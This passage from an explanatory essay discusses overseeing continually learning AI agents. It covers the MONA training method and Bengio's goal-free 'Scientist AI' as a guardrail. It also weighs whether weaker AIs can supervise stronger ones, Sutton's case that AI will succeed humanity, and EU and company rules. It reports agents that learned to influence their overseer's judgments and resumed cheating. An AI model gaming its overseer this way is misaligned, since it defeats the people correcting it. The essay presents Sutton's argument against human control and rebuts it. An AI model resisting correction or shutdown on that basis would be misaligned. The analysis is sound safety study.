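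The approval must also be based on a prediction rather than on what happened. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of a model made from each loan summary, the agent learned to influence those decisions, and the smuggling returned. This requirement conflicts directly with the era of experience, because Silver and Sutton object to raters judging a plan before anyone has tried it, and under MONA all the agent's foresight comes from such judgements.

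Farquhar and colleagues expect that a MONA agent could still surpass people, because judging a plan is often easier than devising it, but that it would miss brilliant ideas that nobody can recognise in advance. One example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later admired it, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

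The MONA paper therefore advises against using the method for today's systems, where developers can still catch most problems by monitoring and by fixing rewards. MONA would suit work where a hidden failure would do more harm than a missed discovery. A health assistant might use it for decisions about medication, but learn from outcomes when choosing which podcast to suggest. Developers can also let the agent look a few steps further ahead. In the grid experiment, this helped agents with poor overseers do the task, but the cheating returned when the agents looked far enough ahead.

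### A scientist without goals

In February 2025, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. One part would use data to form theories of how the world works, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain. From a web page that praises a miracle cure, it should infer that someone wanted to sell the cure, whereas a language model mostly learns to write more praise.

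The system would keep many theories and weight each by how well it fits the data:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory).

Suppose the health assistant is about to recommend a supplement. One theory, with a 90% probability of being correct, puts the chance of harm at 1%, and a rival theory, with a 10% probability, puts it at 60%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9%. If the developer's limit is 5%, a Scientist AI serving as a guardrail would block the recommendation. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 1% and allow it.

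This would let an agent keep learning while a separate system judged each of its actions. That system would have no goals, so it would gain nothing by approving an action. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build such a system, with about $30 million in initial funding.

The proposal has some difficulties. Anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Its predictions could also change what they predict, as when a forecast of a bank's failure causes a run on the bank. There are far too many possible theories to check them all, so a real system would have to approximate the sum over them and might leave out the theory that matters.

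A system that never acts also depends on others for its data. Silver and Sutton would say that it can't take the measurement needed to decide between two theories. It could recommend an experiment for people to run, which would be slower but would leave them in control of the laboratory.

### Could weaker AIs supervise stronger ones?

Most plans for overseeing advanced AI rely on other AI, because people can't read millions of actions. Byrnes doubts that this would work for the agents he expects. He accepts that today's language models are trustworthy enough, but wrote in 2025 that they weren't competent enough to make a big difference. Their progress since then weakens this part of his argument, though proving theorems is a different skill from spotting a dishonest business plan.

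He also thinks that a weaker agent could be corrupted by supervising a stronger one. The supervisor would have to learn the stronger agent's new ideas to follow them, and those ideas might change its aims as they had changed the stronger agent's. Developers could limit this by using a frozen supervisor and restarting it from the same weights for each check. But it would then never learn the new ideas, so it might not understand what it was checking.

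His strongest objection is that a supervisor may lack the context to judge an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent has spent six months building a company, and a supervisor checks one decision in every thousand. To judge whether the agent was wise to turn down a supplier, the supervisor might have to repeat much of the agent's work learning about the business. Complete records would help if the agent wrote them honestly. Some decisions also need little context to judge. For example, a payment to an unknown account is suspicious in any company. AI supervisors therefore seem more useful for catching plain violations than for judging whether a long strategy serves the agent's owner. MONA's overseers would have the same difficulty in long projects.

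### Sutton's case against control

All of these methods are meant to keep people in control, but Sutton questions whether people should be. In talks during 2025 he compared calls for central control of AI with calls for central control of people, and argued that both come from fear. He prefers decentralised cooperation, in which people and AIs with different goals trade and work together because they all benefit.

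Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview that AI will eventually succeed humanity as the main power. He argued that no single authority speaks for the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He compared AIs to children, whose parents can teach them good values without planning their lives.

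A government or company that controlled all advanced AI could abuse it, and a single mistake would spread everywhere. But a person who opposes central control can still want to be able to correct her own health assistant or switch it off.

Cooperation among people also depends on conditions that may not hold for AI. People need one another, can punish cheats, and mostly care what others think. An agent much stronger than its partners might need nothing from them, and Byrnes's remark about the other 5% of situations applies here. Children inherit social drives from their parents, while an agent that starts from random weights gets only what its designers put into the reward. Sutton may be right that AI will gain power, which gives people more reason to care about the values of the AI that does.

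### What the rules say about learning after release

The European Union's AI Act addresses continued learning in its rules for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, credit decisions and many medical devices. A provider must have such a system assessed before putting it on the market, and again after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it and described it in the documents for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from.

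This suits a health assistant that adjusts the length of workouts within fixed limits, but not Silver and Sutton's agents, which are meant to discover what nobody planned. A provider could describe the learning method in advance but not the strategies it will find. Continual learning would hardly be practical if every unplanned strategy required a new assessment. But an assessment based only on a general description of the method would give little information about what the agent does a year later.

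The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's further training of a model as part of that model's life cycle, so the duties still apply if the provider keeps training it.

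Companies' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category. It sets a "High" level for a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would, and a "Critical" level for one that could fully automate AI research.

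Those levels measure how much a model could speed up AI development. An assistant that rewrites its own memory every night could stay far below them and still learn to give refunds to everyone or to stop refusing dangerous requests. To catch that, a framework would need a threshold based on how much a system has changed since its last test.
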